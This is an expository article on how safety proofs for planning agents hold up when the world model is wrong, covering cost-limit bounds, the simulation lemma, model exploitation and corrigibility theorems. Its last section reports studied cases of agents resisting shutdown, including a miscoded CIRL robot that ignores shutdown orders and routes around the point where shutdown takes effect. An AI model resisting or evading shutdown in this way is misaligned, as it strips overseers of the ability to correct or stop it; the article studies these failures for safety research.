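# How well safety proofs about planning agents survive a wrong world model

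## What a safety proof about a planning agent assumes

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. Its world model explicitly describes which states exist, what the agent can observe and how likely each outcome of each action is. Its objective scores outcomes, and its search procedure tries out courses of action in the model and picks the one that scores best there. Chess programs and many robot controllers work this way.

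Researchers have proved that some planning agents accept shutdown, keep the chance of an accident under a limit, or pursue the goal their designers had in mind. Each theorem applies to an agent whose environment matches its model. The real environment always differs from the model to some degree. Any such difference is called misspecification, whether it is a slightly wrong probability or a whole kind of event missing from the model. How much of a theorem still holds under misspecification depends at least as much on what is wrong with the model as on how wrong it is.

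### Models, policies and limits

The standard formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets it out, an MDP consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function;
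- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step counts less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. A policy is the rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. Its value is the reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

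J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead consequences affect the agent's choices. Planning means looking for a policy with a high J. Since J depends on the transition model, a policy can have different values in the model and in reality, and the planner can compute only its value in the model.

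A constrained MDP adds a safety cost to each step and requires the expected total cost to stay below a fixed limit. A policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out, however much reward it collects.

In most applications the agent also cannot observe the state directly. It has camera images or sensor readings, and it needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn their models, describes the agent in this partially observable setting as acting on its history of observations and actions. The agent uses that history to form a belief, often a probability for each state it might be in.

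A delivery robot in an office building can reach the mail room by a short route past an open stairwell or by a long route with no stairs. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and everything else has a cost of 0, so the expected total cost of a trip is the probability of a fall. The operator sets the limit at 0.01. In the robot's model, the short route has a fall risk of 0.001, so the planner picks it because it is faster and satisfies the constraint. The proof that this policy keeps the risk under the limit takes one line, since the modeled risk of 0.001 is less than 0.01.

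The real fall risk on the short route is 0.02, perhaps because the floor by the stairwell is more slippery than the floor where the engineers measured the brakes. The proof is still valid, but the robot is unsafe because about twenty falls occur over a thousand trips, while the model predicts one and the limit allows ten.

The wrong number changed the robot's route as well as the prediction. With 0.02 in the model, the constraint would have ruled out the short route and the robot would have taken the long one. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives a general reason to expect this. The best solution to an optimisation problem often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. A planner that searches widely therefore tends to find options that look good because the model is wrong about them, which is known as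 model exploitation.

### The if–then form of a guarantee

Every safety proof about a planning agent shows that *if the environment is M, then the agent's behaviour has property P*. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the environment its own symbol in the formula to make the assumptions about it explicit, and adds that verification has to assume that both the environment description and the property are correct.

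The property P differs between three families of theorem. Corrigibility theorems show that the agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, provoking or evading them, typically because in the model it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Constraint satisfaction theorems bound the expected safety cost, or the probability of reaching a forbidden state, as in the robot's case. Reward design theorems connect the reward the designers wrote down to their actual objective. Some of this work treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers want, which the agent may weigh against other evidence.

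On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. A correctness proof shows that a program agrees with a specification, but people write both in terms of one model. If the moon is absent from the model, it is absent from both. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", and pointed out that simulation has the same limitation because a simulator is also built on a model.

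The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that a running program is physical and causal, so no deductive proof could guarantee its performance. This seems too strong. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Newton's laws are also a wrong model, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson holds that every simplifying assumption behind a proof needs some answer, though not necessarily another proof. Smith's point still holds, but it becomes a practical question about which assumptions failed and by how much.

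The question has become more pressing as proofs have become easier to produce. OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the company Theorem, has AI agents write machine-checked proofs that open-source software never crashes, and it covers 123 libraries. It defines "never crashes" using the small test programs that developers already keep, each of which calls the library in one fixed way. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) construct an example of what can go wrong in *Pre-QED*. Their test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof of safety holds for every input up to 64 megabytes. But a program that legally reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The test program is in effect the environment model, and it includes only callers that read once. Lim and colleagues propose test programs that cover every legal order of calls,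 but acknowledge that proofs about these are harder.

### When the environment is not M

If the environment is not M, the theorem is still true, but it does not establish whether P holds. Three things can then happen, and the robot example can illustrate each.

P may still hold when the model is wrong. If the real fall risk had been 0.008, the model would be wrong by a factor of eight, but the risk would still be under the limit of 0.01. The slack is the gap between the limit and the risk that the proof predicts. The robot starts with a slack of 0.009, and this error would use up 0.007 of it. P holds more reliably if the proof never used the false part of the model, or if the engineers built a model that allows more behaviour than the environment can produce. Seshia and colleagues describe such permissive models as normal practice in the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers.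 Proofs that cover a whole set of models at once extend the same idea.

P may still hold in a weaker, quantifiable form. If the engineers know only that the model's fall risk is off by at most 0.019, they cannot promise a risk of at most 0.01, but they can promise one of at most 0.02. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives a simple formula for tasks of n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 after a hundred steps, 0.37 after a thousand and less than 0.01 after five thousand, when it rules out almost nothing. The value of ε has to come from somewhere other than the proof.

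A safety proof may also imply nothing about the real risk. Suppose the cleaners prop open a fire door onto the stairs on Fridays, and the model contains no fire door. The real risk on a Friday might be 0.0001 or 0.5, and the proof gives no reason to favour either. Wang and colleagues note that any planner that predicts no violations may still be unsafe if its model omits the relevant event. The missile-warning system at Thule had this problem because it didn't account for the moon.

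### Kinds of misspecification

Wrong probabilities are the mildest kind of model error. The robot's 0.001 is an example, since the model includes falls but rates them too low. Dietterich separates errors like this, where the model is explicitly incorrect, from aspects of the world that the model leaves out. He argues that omissions would remain even if engineers dealt with everything else, because nobody can list all the preconditions or consequences of an action. Starting a car, for example, requires fuel and a charged battery, but also that no potato is blocking the tail pipe. A complete model would also be undesirable. Dietterich summarises learning theory as a ratio in which the error rate rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data. Each variable that engineers add to fix an omission therefore makes the other probabilities harder to estimate from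 the same data.

A world model can omit an event, like the fire door, or a variable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that tracks user demand but not battery level, so it cannot make good decisions about charging. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned model can drop such variables without any visible loss, because two situations may look equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

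*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops the standard MDP assumption that the decision maker knows all the states and actions. It adds an "explore" action, through which an agent may discover actions it was unaware of, and proves that if the chance of discovery is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally, even when it knows how many actions it is missing. The paper treats unknown states as less of a problem, because an agent that reaches one can add it to the model and continue. That is reasonable for learning but offers little reassurance about safety, because reaching the unknown state may itself be the accident.

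An error in the observation model distorts the agent's belief about its current state without changing the transition probabilities. For example, a robot's estimate of its fall risk may be exactly right for every spot on the floor, while reflections from a polished surface cause an error of half a metre in its estimate of its own position.

People are part of most environments, and they are hard to model. Seshia and colleagues point out that a probabilistic model of a human driver has to account for how much drivers vary, and that a model learned from data is only as good as the data and the features the designer chose. They also discuss a more cautious option, which Dalrymple and colleagues favour because it keeps models understandable. It is to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and prove safety for all of them. But a broad set may make the proof impossible. If the model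 permits office workers to shove the robot down the stairs, no policy on the short route is safe. Seshia and colleagues expect a similar problem in city traffic, where a model that allows too much behaviour would overwhelm engineers with spurious bug reports.

A wrong objective is a separate fault from a wrong world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* splits the MDP into an "environment", which has no reward function, and a "task", which has no transition model, and either can be wrong while the other is perfect. Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The program provably meets its specification, but the specification doesn't capture what its author wanted. The robot's operator would have the same problem if the limit counted falls but ignored collisions with people on the stairs.

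Finally, the environment can change after the proof. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a self-driving vehicle that engineers validated under certain conditions of visibility and sensing, and that must keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold. *DARLING* (2026), a paper on learning in changing environments, points out that an agent can detect a change only in places it has some chance of visiting. For example, a robot that uses the stairwell route only when the other corridor is blocked will have no warning if the floor there has been newly waxed.

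### What a numerical model error can express

Mathematical work on wrong models usually starts from a figure for the model error. A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For the short route, where the only outcomes are "fall" and "no fall", it is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. This exceeds the slack of 0.009, so the error is large enough to break the limit.

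This measure covers wrong probabilities by construction, and it also covers wrong observation models. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the expected error in the agent's belief after t steps. The bound is a mismatch term, which combines the errors of the observation and transition models, multiplied by (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α reflects how much of the old error each update carries forward. If α is 0.9, this factor never exceeds 10, however long the agent runs.

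Model error only partly captures an event missing from the model M. Once someone has thought of an open fire door, for example, they can add it to M with probability zero, and the model error is then at least the real probability of finding the door open. That figure measures how often the model fails, but not what happens next. M has no transitions out of a state it lacks, so a cautious bound has to assume the worst from there on. Before anyone has thought of the door, or watched the real building long enough to come across it, there is no figure. A missing variable causes a different problem. If the outcome of driving up a ramp depends on battery charge, and the state doesn't include charge, there is no single true probability to compare with the model's, because the right answer depends on when the robot last charged.

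People may change their behavior in response to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case a failure rate from earlier test driving no longer applies. For the same reason, a model error measured under one policy may be wrong for the next, unless the model includes how people adapt. In a changing environment, the model error also changes over time, so last month's measurement may not hold today. If the objective is wrong, the agent can do something its designers never wanted even when the model error is zero. The difference between the written reward and the intended one is a separate quantity, and measuring it requires some access to what was intended.

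A well-defined error figure can still mislead, because it treats all errors of the same size alike. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect an agent's model to be uniformly accurate across a large environment, and proposes certifying only the transitions on which the agent demonstrably performs well. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as whether a plan is admissible. An error of 0.019 in the probability that a lift arrives late delays the robot slightly, while the same error at the stairwell puts it over the limit. Averaging makes the figure more misleading. If the stairwell is one of a thousand equally weighted transitions and the other 999 are exact, the average model error is 0.000019, but the robot still falls on one trip in fifty.

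## Mathematical bounds on the effect of model error

A planner can compute a policy's expected cost only in its model, so its designers need to know how much the real expected cost can differ from that estimate. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which uses a bound on the model's error at each step to bound the error in the total expected cost. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that builds its model from experience and has to decide when the model is good enough to plan with.

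### The simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy runs in the real environment and in a model that differs from it only in its transition probabilities. Both have the same states, actions and costs, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. Let V(s) be the real expected total cost from state s, with later costs discounted by γ per step, and let W(s) be the same quantity in the model. Deriving a bound on the gap between V(s) and W(s) takes five steps.

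1. The total cost from s is the cost now plus γ times the expected total from the next state. The cost now is the same in both environments and cancels. So V(s) − W(s) is γ times the difference between the average of V over the real next states and the average of W over the modelled ones.
2. Add and subtract the average of V over the modelled next states. This splits the difference into two parts: V averaged over two different distributions, and V − W averaged over a single distribution.
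3. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the two distributions differ by at most d. The first part is therefore at most d/(1 − γ).
4. The second part is at most D, the largest gap between V and W at any state.
5. Together these give D ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives **D ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²**.

The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can occur at every step and each error can affect all the costs after it. For errors in the modeled costs, the horizon appears only once. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the cost of each step adds at most 0.1 to the total, while the same error in the transition probabilities can add 9.9. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison and concludes that errors in the reward function are less serious.

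Papers on the simulation lemma measure model error in different ways, and confusing the measures can make a bound wrong by a factor of two or much more. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) adds up the absolute differences between the real and modelled distributions over next states, which gives twice the total variation distance. Anyone who puts a total variation distance into its formula without doubling it gets half the correct bound. Kearns and Singh limited the error in each individual probability, which is a much weaker condition when there are many states. Suppose the real next state is equally likely to be any of 1,000 states, and the model spreads the probability evenly over only 500 of them. Each probability is then wrong by 0.001, but the total variation distance is 0.5.

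For this reason the original lemma requires the error in each probability to be at most about (ε/NTG)², leaving out constant factors, where ε is the acceptable error in the total, N the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest possible total. With N, T and G all equal to 100 and ε = 1, that is 10⁻¹². For the same values, the total variation form requires d to be about 10⁻⁴. Kearns and Singh only had to show that the required amount of experience grows as a polynomial in these quantities, so the loose version was enough.

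### The tight bound

Even the modern form overcounts, because Step 3 adds a probability of d at every time step, as if the two runs had agreed completely until then. For large d or long horizons, the total exceeds 1.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap, which is the share of probability that the real and modelled state distributions still have in common. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of it, so after t steps at least (1 − d)ᵗ is left. Within the overlap the two runs have the same costs. Outside it, the worst case is that one run pays 1 and the other 0. Adding up γᵗ(1 − (1 − d)ᵗ) over all steps gives

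D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total cost is 100, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Total variation error per step | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The tight bound grows sub-linearly with the error. Raising the error from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by only about 5.5. At an error of 0.1, the lemma's bound is vacuous, since no policy can lose more than 100. But the tight bound improves on the lemma's mostly where it is already too large to be useful for safety. For small errors, the two bounds are nearly the same.

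Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no better bound is possible from d and γ alone. In a safety version of their example, the model has a robot staying in a safe state forever at no cost. In reality, each step has probability d of moving the robot to a state where every later step costs 1. The modelled cost is 0, but the real cost equals the tight bound. A smaller bound requires more information about the error, such as which transitions it affects.

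Without discounting, the overlap is easier to interpret. It can shrink by the same product as in the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, so with an error of 0.001 per step, the probability that the real and modelled runs have diverged after 1,000 steps can be as high as 63%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound that adds the errors, so the probability of diverging is at most the number of steps times the error per step. With the same error, this gives 10% for 100 steps, compared with 9.5% from the product, and 100% for 1,000 steps, which is vacuous.

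Total variation distance is a poor measure for continuous quantities such as position. If the model predicts that the robot stops at 2.000 metres and the robot stops at 2.001, the two distributions have no outcome in common and their distance is 1. For environments without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures the error as a distance between predicted and real states. Its version of the lemma holds only if γL(1 + K) < 1, where L limits how much the environment amplifies a small difference in state or action, and K limits how much the policy amplifies a small difference in state. With γ = 0.99, L(1 + K) must be below about 1.01. A balancing robot whose small tilts grow into large ones would fail this condition unless its designers found a measure of distance in which the controlled system shrinks differences.

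### When a cost limit survives

The real expected cost is at most the modelled cost plus the bound, so a policy is still guaranteed to meet a cost limit if its slack (the limit minus its modelled cost) exceeds the bound. Suppose the limit is 20, γ = 0.99, and the model error is at most 0.001 per step, which gives a bound of 9.0. A policy with a modelled cost of 10 is safe because its slack is 10. A policy with a modelled cost of 12 has a slack of only 8, so the proof no longer holds. That policy may well meet the limit in practice, since the bound covers the case in which every error is as large as possible and has the worst possible consequences. Errors in parts of the environment the policy never visits don't affect its cost, and errors elsewhere partly cancel.

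For the delivery robot, a fall counts as 1 and ends the trip, so the error in its fall risk is at most the probability that the real and modelled runs diverge. If the short route takes 300 steps and the slack is 0.009, the model error has to be below about 0.00003 per step. Few engineers could guarantee that for a floor that people walk on and clean.

The same inequality gives a weaker result about reward. As Lobel and Parr explain, a policy that is best in the model may be worse in reality than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the first policy's reward and underestimate the second's. For a cost limit, the single bound is enough because it compares the same policy in the model and in reality, and it holds for every policy, including the one the planner picks.

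Unfortunately, planning tends to use up the slack. Suppose the policy with the highest reward would break the limit, and the best policy within the limit still has some slack. Before each trip, the agent could choose randomly between the two, with a small probability of following the higher-reward policy. Expected reward and expected cost both change in proportion to that probability, so a small enough one raises the reward and keeps the cost under the limit. The policy with slack therefore cannot have been the best within the limit. This argument works in general because a constrained MDP is a linear program, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) sets out. Its unknowns are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state.

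So whenever the limit constrains the optimal policy, the policy's modelled cost equals the limit. Suppose the robot's model gives a fall risk of 0.02 for the short route and 0 for the long one. Under a limit of 0.01, the best policy takes the short route on half of its trips. If the short route's real risk is 0.0201, the policy's overall risk is 0.01005, which exceeds the limit. Any adverse error, however small, therefore makes the guarantee as stated false, although a small error produces only a small excess.

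A wrong starting distribution can do the same even when every transition probability is right. Tercan and Ozay point out that an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, while in a constrained MDP the best policy depends on how often the agent starts in each state. If 10% of the robot's trips start on a floor where its policy has a risk of 0.1 and the other trips carry no risk, the average risk is 0.01. It rises to 0.02 if 20% of trips start there.

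Designers can compensate for model error by having the agent plan against a stricter limit than the real one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes "relaxed feasibility", where the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, from "strict feasibility", where it may not exceed it. For strict feasibility, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by εζ/32, where ε is the loss of reward that the designers accept and ζ, the Slater constant, is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit.

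Tightening the limit cannot work if the Slater constant, which is the slack of the most cautious policy, is smaller than the bound. The slack rule then cannot certify any policy, and the designers need a better model or a higher limit. Both papers deal with models estimated from samples, where enough data makes the error as small as one likes. More data does not remove the error caused by leaving a variable such as battery charge out of the model. Robust planning also builds in slack, by proving a limit for a whole set of models at once.

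### Where small errors have large effects

The simulation lemma implies that the error in the total cost goes to zero as the model error goes to zero. This depends on discounting or a fixed number of steps, and on costs that cannot exceed 1, but some guarantees meet neither condition.

If the model gives an accident zero probability at every step, the planner can prove that the accident *never* happens. But if the real probability is one in a million per step, the chance of an accident over unlimited time is 1, and it would still be 1 if the per-step error were arbitrarily smaller. A claim about only the first thousand steps would be much more accurate, since the real chance of an accident in that period is about 0.001.

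*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) shows that, in games of chance with long-run objectives, the best achievable probability of winning changes continuously with the transition probabilities if the model and reality give probability zero to the same transitions. The paper also proves that this condition is necessary. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that adding a little probability to every transition that had none makes every policy reach the target state with probability 1. If the target is an accident, all policies are then equally unsafe in the long run, and the model gives no reason to prefer the careful ones.

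Standard measures of how differently two systems behave can jump for the same reason. For example, over unlimited time, a machine with a tiny chance of stopping at each step will, with probability 1, behave differently from one that runs forever. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when one such measure is continuous and gives an efficient algorithm to check it. An engineer could at least use the algorithm to find out which comparisons are fragile before relying on them.

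Control theory has a well-known example of a different kind, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It controls a linear system with random noise so as to minimise a quadratic cost, using an estimate of the state based on noisy measurements. It is optimal when the model is exact. Engineers knew that the version with perfect measurements stays stable even if its gain, the strength of its control input, is wrong by a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full regulator has no guaranteed margin for such errors.

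The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let q be both the weight on state errors and the strength of the noise, and let f = 2 + √(4 + q). The system becomes unstable if the real gain exceeds the modelled gain by more than a fraction 1/f², which is 5.6% for q = 1 and about 0.01% for q = 10,000. Each design has some margin, but a designer can make it as small as they like by increasing q, and the controller will still be optimal. The simulation lemma doesn't rule this out because the cost in an unstable system grows without limit. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design separately, since a proof of optimality doesn't establish them.

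### The selection effect

So far the model error has been a fixed quantity. But model exploitation tends to make it larger for the policy a planner chooses than for a typical one.

Suppose there are 100 routes, each with a real accident risk of 0.02, and engineers try each route 100 times to estimate its risk. A given route shows no accident with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so about 13 routes have a clean record. The planner picks one of these. Its model gives the route a risk of 0, so the route appears to meet a limit of 0.01 by the widest possible margin, although its real risk is twice the limit. The engineers made no mistake in estimating any single route, and the average of their estimates is about right, so the bias comes entirely from choosing a route with the lowest estimate.

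The usual statistical safeguard also fails when the planner chooses a route based on the trial results. If someone picks a route in advance and it has no accidents in 100 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that its risk is below 0.03. But suppose there are 100 routes, each tested 100 times, and the real risk of each is 0.04. The chance that at least one route has no accidents is about 82%. If one does, the planner will choose it, and the claim that its risk is below 0.03 will be false.

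One standard correction is to require confidence in all 100 estimates at once, which raises the upper limit on risk for a route with no recorded accidents from 0.03 to about 0.073. The other is to test the chosen route again with new data. About 300 further trials without an accident would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01. That many trials are feasible for one delivery route, but the planner may choose another route as soon as its model changes.

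A limit on the model's largest error over all transitions holds even if the planner favours transitions the model gets wrong, because it applies to every transition. A limit on the average error still allows large errors on individual transitions, and Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a policy can learn to visit a single badly modelled transition repeatedly. Experimenters have often seen this in planners with learned models.

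### How anyone could know the error

All these bounds depend on d, the largest model error over every state and action. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of the lemma, since d is difficult to keep small or even assess. Estimating a single probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 trials, and a model has many probabilities to estimate.

Average error on data collected by an earlier policy is much easier to measure. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma for this case, with a second term for how much the new policy differs from the old one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, the bound becomes vacuous once the new policy chooses one of them about 50.25% of the time. This version therefore applies only to planners that hardly change the old policy's behaviour, so in practice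 it certifies very little.

Data from the agent's own operation can also miss errors about actions it hasn't tried. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) consider a shop that always places the same order and sells out. Its records don't show whether a larger order would have sold too. If the effects of an untried action drift, recalibrating from such records will not reveal the change, and the total loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the time horizon. Parikh and colleagues also prove that detecting drift requires risking a loss, because every test of the untried action incurs one if nothing has changed and that action is worse. The loss is mostly money in their setting, but near a stairwell it could be the accident that the model was supposed to prevent.

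Searching for the worst error has the same drawback. Dann and colleagues show that finding the policy for which the model is most wrong is a planning problem, in which the reward at each step is the model's error at that step. Someone could solve this problem and send the agent to the places the solution identifies, but only where a bad surprise would be tolerable.

Perhaps competence could serve as evidence instead. If an agent does well at many difficult tasks in the real environment, it seems that its model can't be badly wrong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent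 one can then reconstruct every transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals that it cannot both achieve. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down p. The agent needs no explicit model for this, since its policy alone contains the information. If an agent plans almost optimally in a model of its own, the same procedure recovers that model. But Richens and colleagues also prove that the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes implies nothing about the transition probabilities.

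The theorem is weakest for rare events, which matter most for safety. With the real fall risk of 0.02, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.021, so an agent this competent could still have a model that puts the risk at 0.001. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions. The theorem's assumptions are also restrictive, since the agent must observe the state fully, the environment must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The last condition excludes irreversible accidents, such as a fall down the stairs that permanently disables the robot.

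*World Models in Pieces* questions whether agents this competent exist. It proves that if a deterministic policy is not optimal and depends only on the present state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal on which it fails the test. The paper therefore asks for competence only on goals that isolate one transition. Its test goals require a particular outcome exactly r times in n attempts, or exactly r + 1 times, and the value of r at which the agent's preference switches gives an estimate of p. For transitions that pass, the error is at most

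1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For the same fall risk, n and δ, this is 0.0086. An estimate of 0.001 would then be impossible, and the robot's mistake would have been detected. This is an improvement, but the procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator, logged data or separate measurements, to decide which transitions pass. So it can only check whether an agent's behaviour fits a probability that is already known.

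The paper also proves that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices and assumes it is competent could therefore infer the wrong model.

Its experiments support the restriction to certified transitions. In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The researchers measured the accuracy of the recovered probabilities in a smaller grid, but they sampled only transitions with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which would exclude a fall risk of 0.02.

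## Corrigibility theorems when the agent's model is wrong

A guarantee that an agent will stay within a cost limit is about the real environment, so any error in the model's transition probabilities can undermine it. Under most corrigibility theorems, however, the agent has no incentive to resist shutdown. Its incentives depend on what its own model predicts, whether or not the predictions are true. A robot with a badly wrong map of a building may therefore still have no reason to disable its off switch, although it might accidentally run over the switch's cable. But in some designs the incentive to accept shutdown comes from one particular belief, and the theorem no longer applies if that belief is wrong.

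*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. An ordinary planning agent fails the second requirement. For example, a mail robot has a reason to prevent the press because it can't deliver mail while it is off.

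### Deference from uncertainty

One proposal is to make the agent unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person and is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

- act at once, which yields U;
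- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

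Suppose the robot believes that a shortcut through a meeting room is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 7. Waiting has an expected value of 9 because the person can veto the shortcut in the bad case, so the veto is worth 2 to the robot.

This result depends on the robot's beliefs about U and about the person. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 18%. Suppose the robot puts the chance of the bad case at 0.001 when the real chance is 0.1. It then expects 9.97 from acting at once and 9.99 − 10.01e from waiting, so it waits only if e is below about 0.2%, and very few people are that reliable.

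Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average slope of the person's probability of consent as U rises) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

Overconfidence shrinks σ², which shrinks the first term. If the robot models the person's decision as a random event unrelated to U, the first term is zero and the robot never gains by waiting. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer; for example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

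Designers can't simply make the robot very uncertain, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification to future work.

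### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a counterexample. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a robot learns what a person values by observing the person's actions. The robot in Carey's game is uncertain about human values, as the off-switch theorem requires, but its list of possible values contains a programming error.

A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 90% of robots the formula is correct. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so these robots value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both values are greater than the safe action's 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In half of these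 cases θ is 1, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games contribute at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

Carey's faulty robot ignores a shutdown order even if the person can give it halfway along the risky path, because the robot expects a payoff of at least 2 from going on and 0 from shutting down. In the off-switch game, an order to stop is evidence that the action is harmful. The faulty robot has no hypothesis in which the action is harmful, so no order could convince it that it should stop.

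Carey then considers a robot with hard-coded shutdown, which must obey a shutdown order whatever it expects. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. Working robots earn 1 and faulty robots earn 0, for an expected value of 0.9. This works even though the faulty robot's reward function is wrong, but only if the robot passes through a state where the order takes effect. When Carey adds a path around that state, the faulty robot takes it to avoid the risk of shutdown, and the expected value is negative again.

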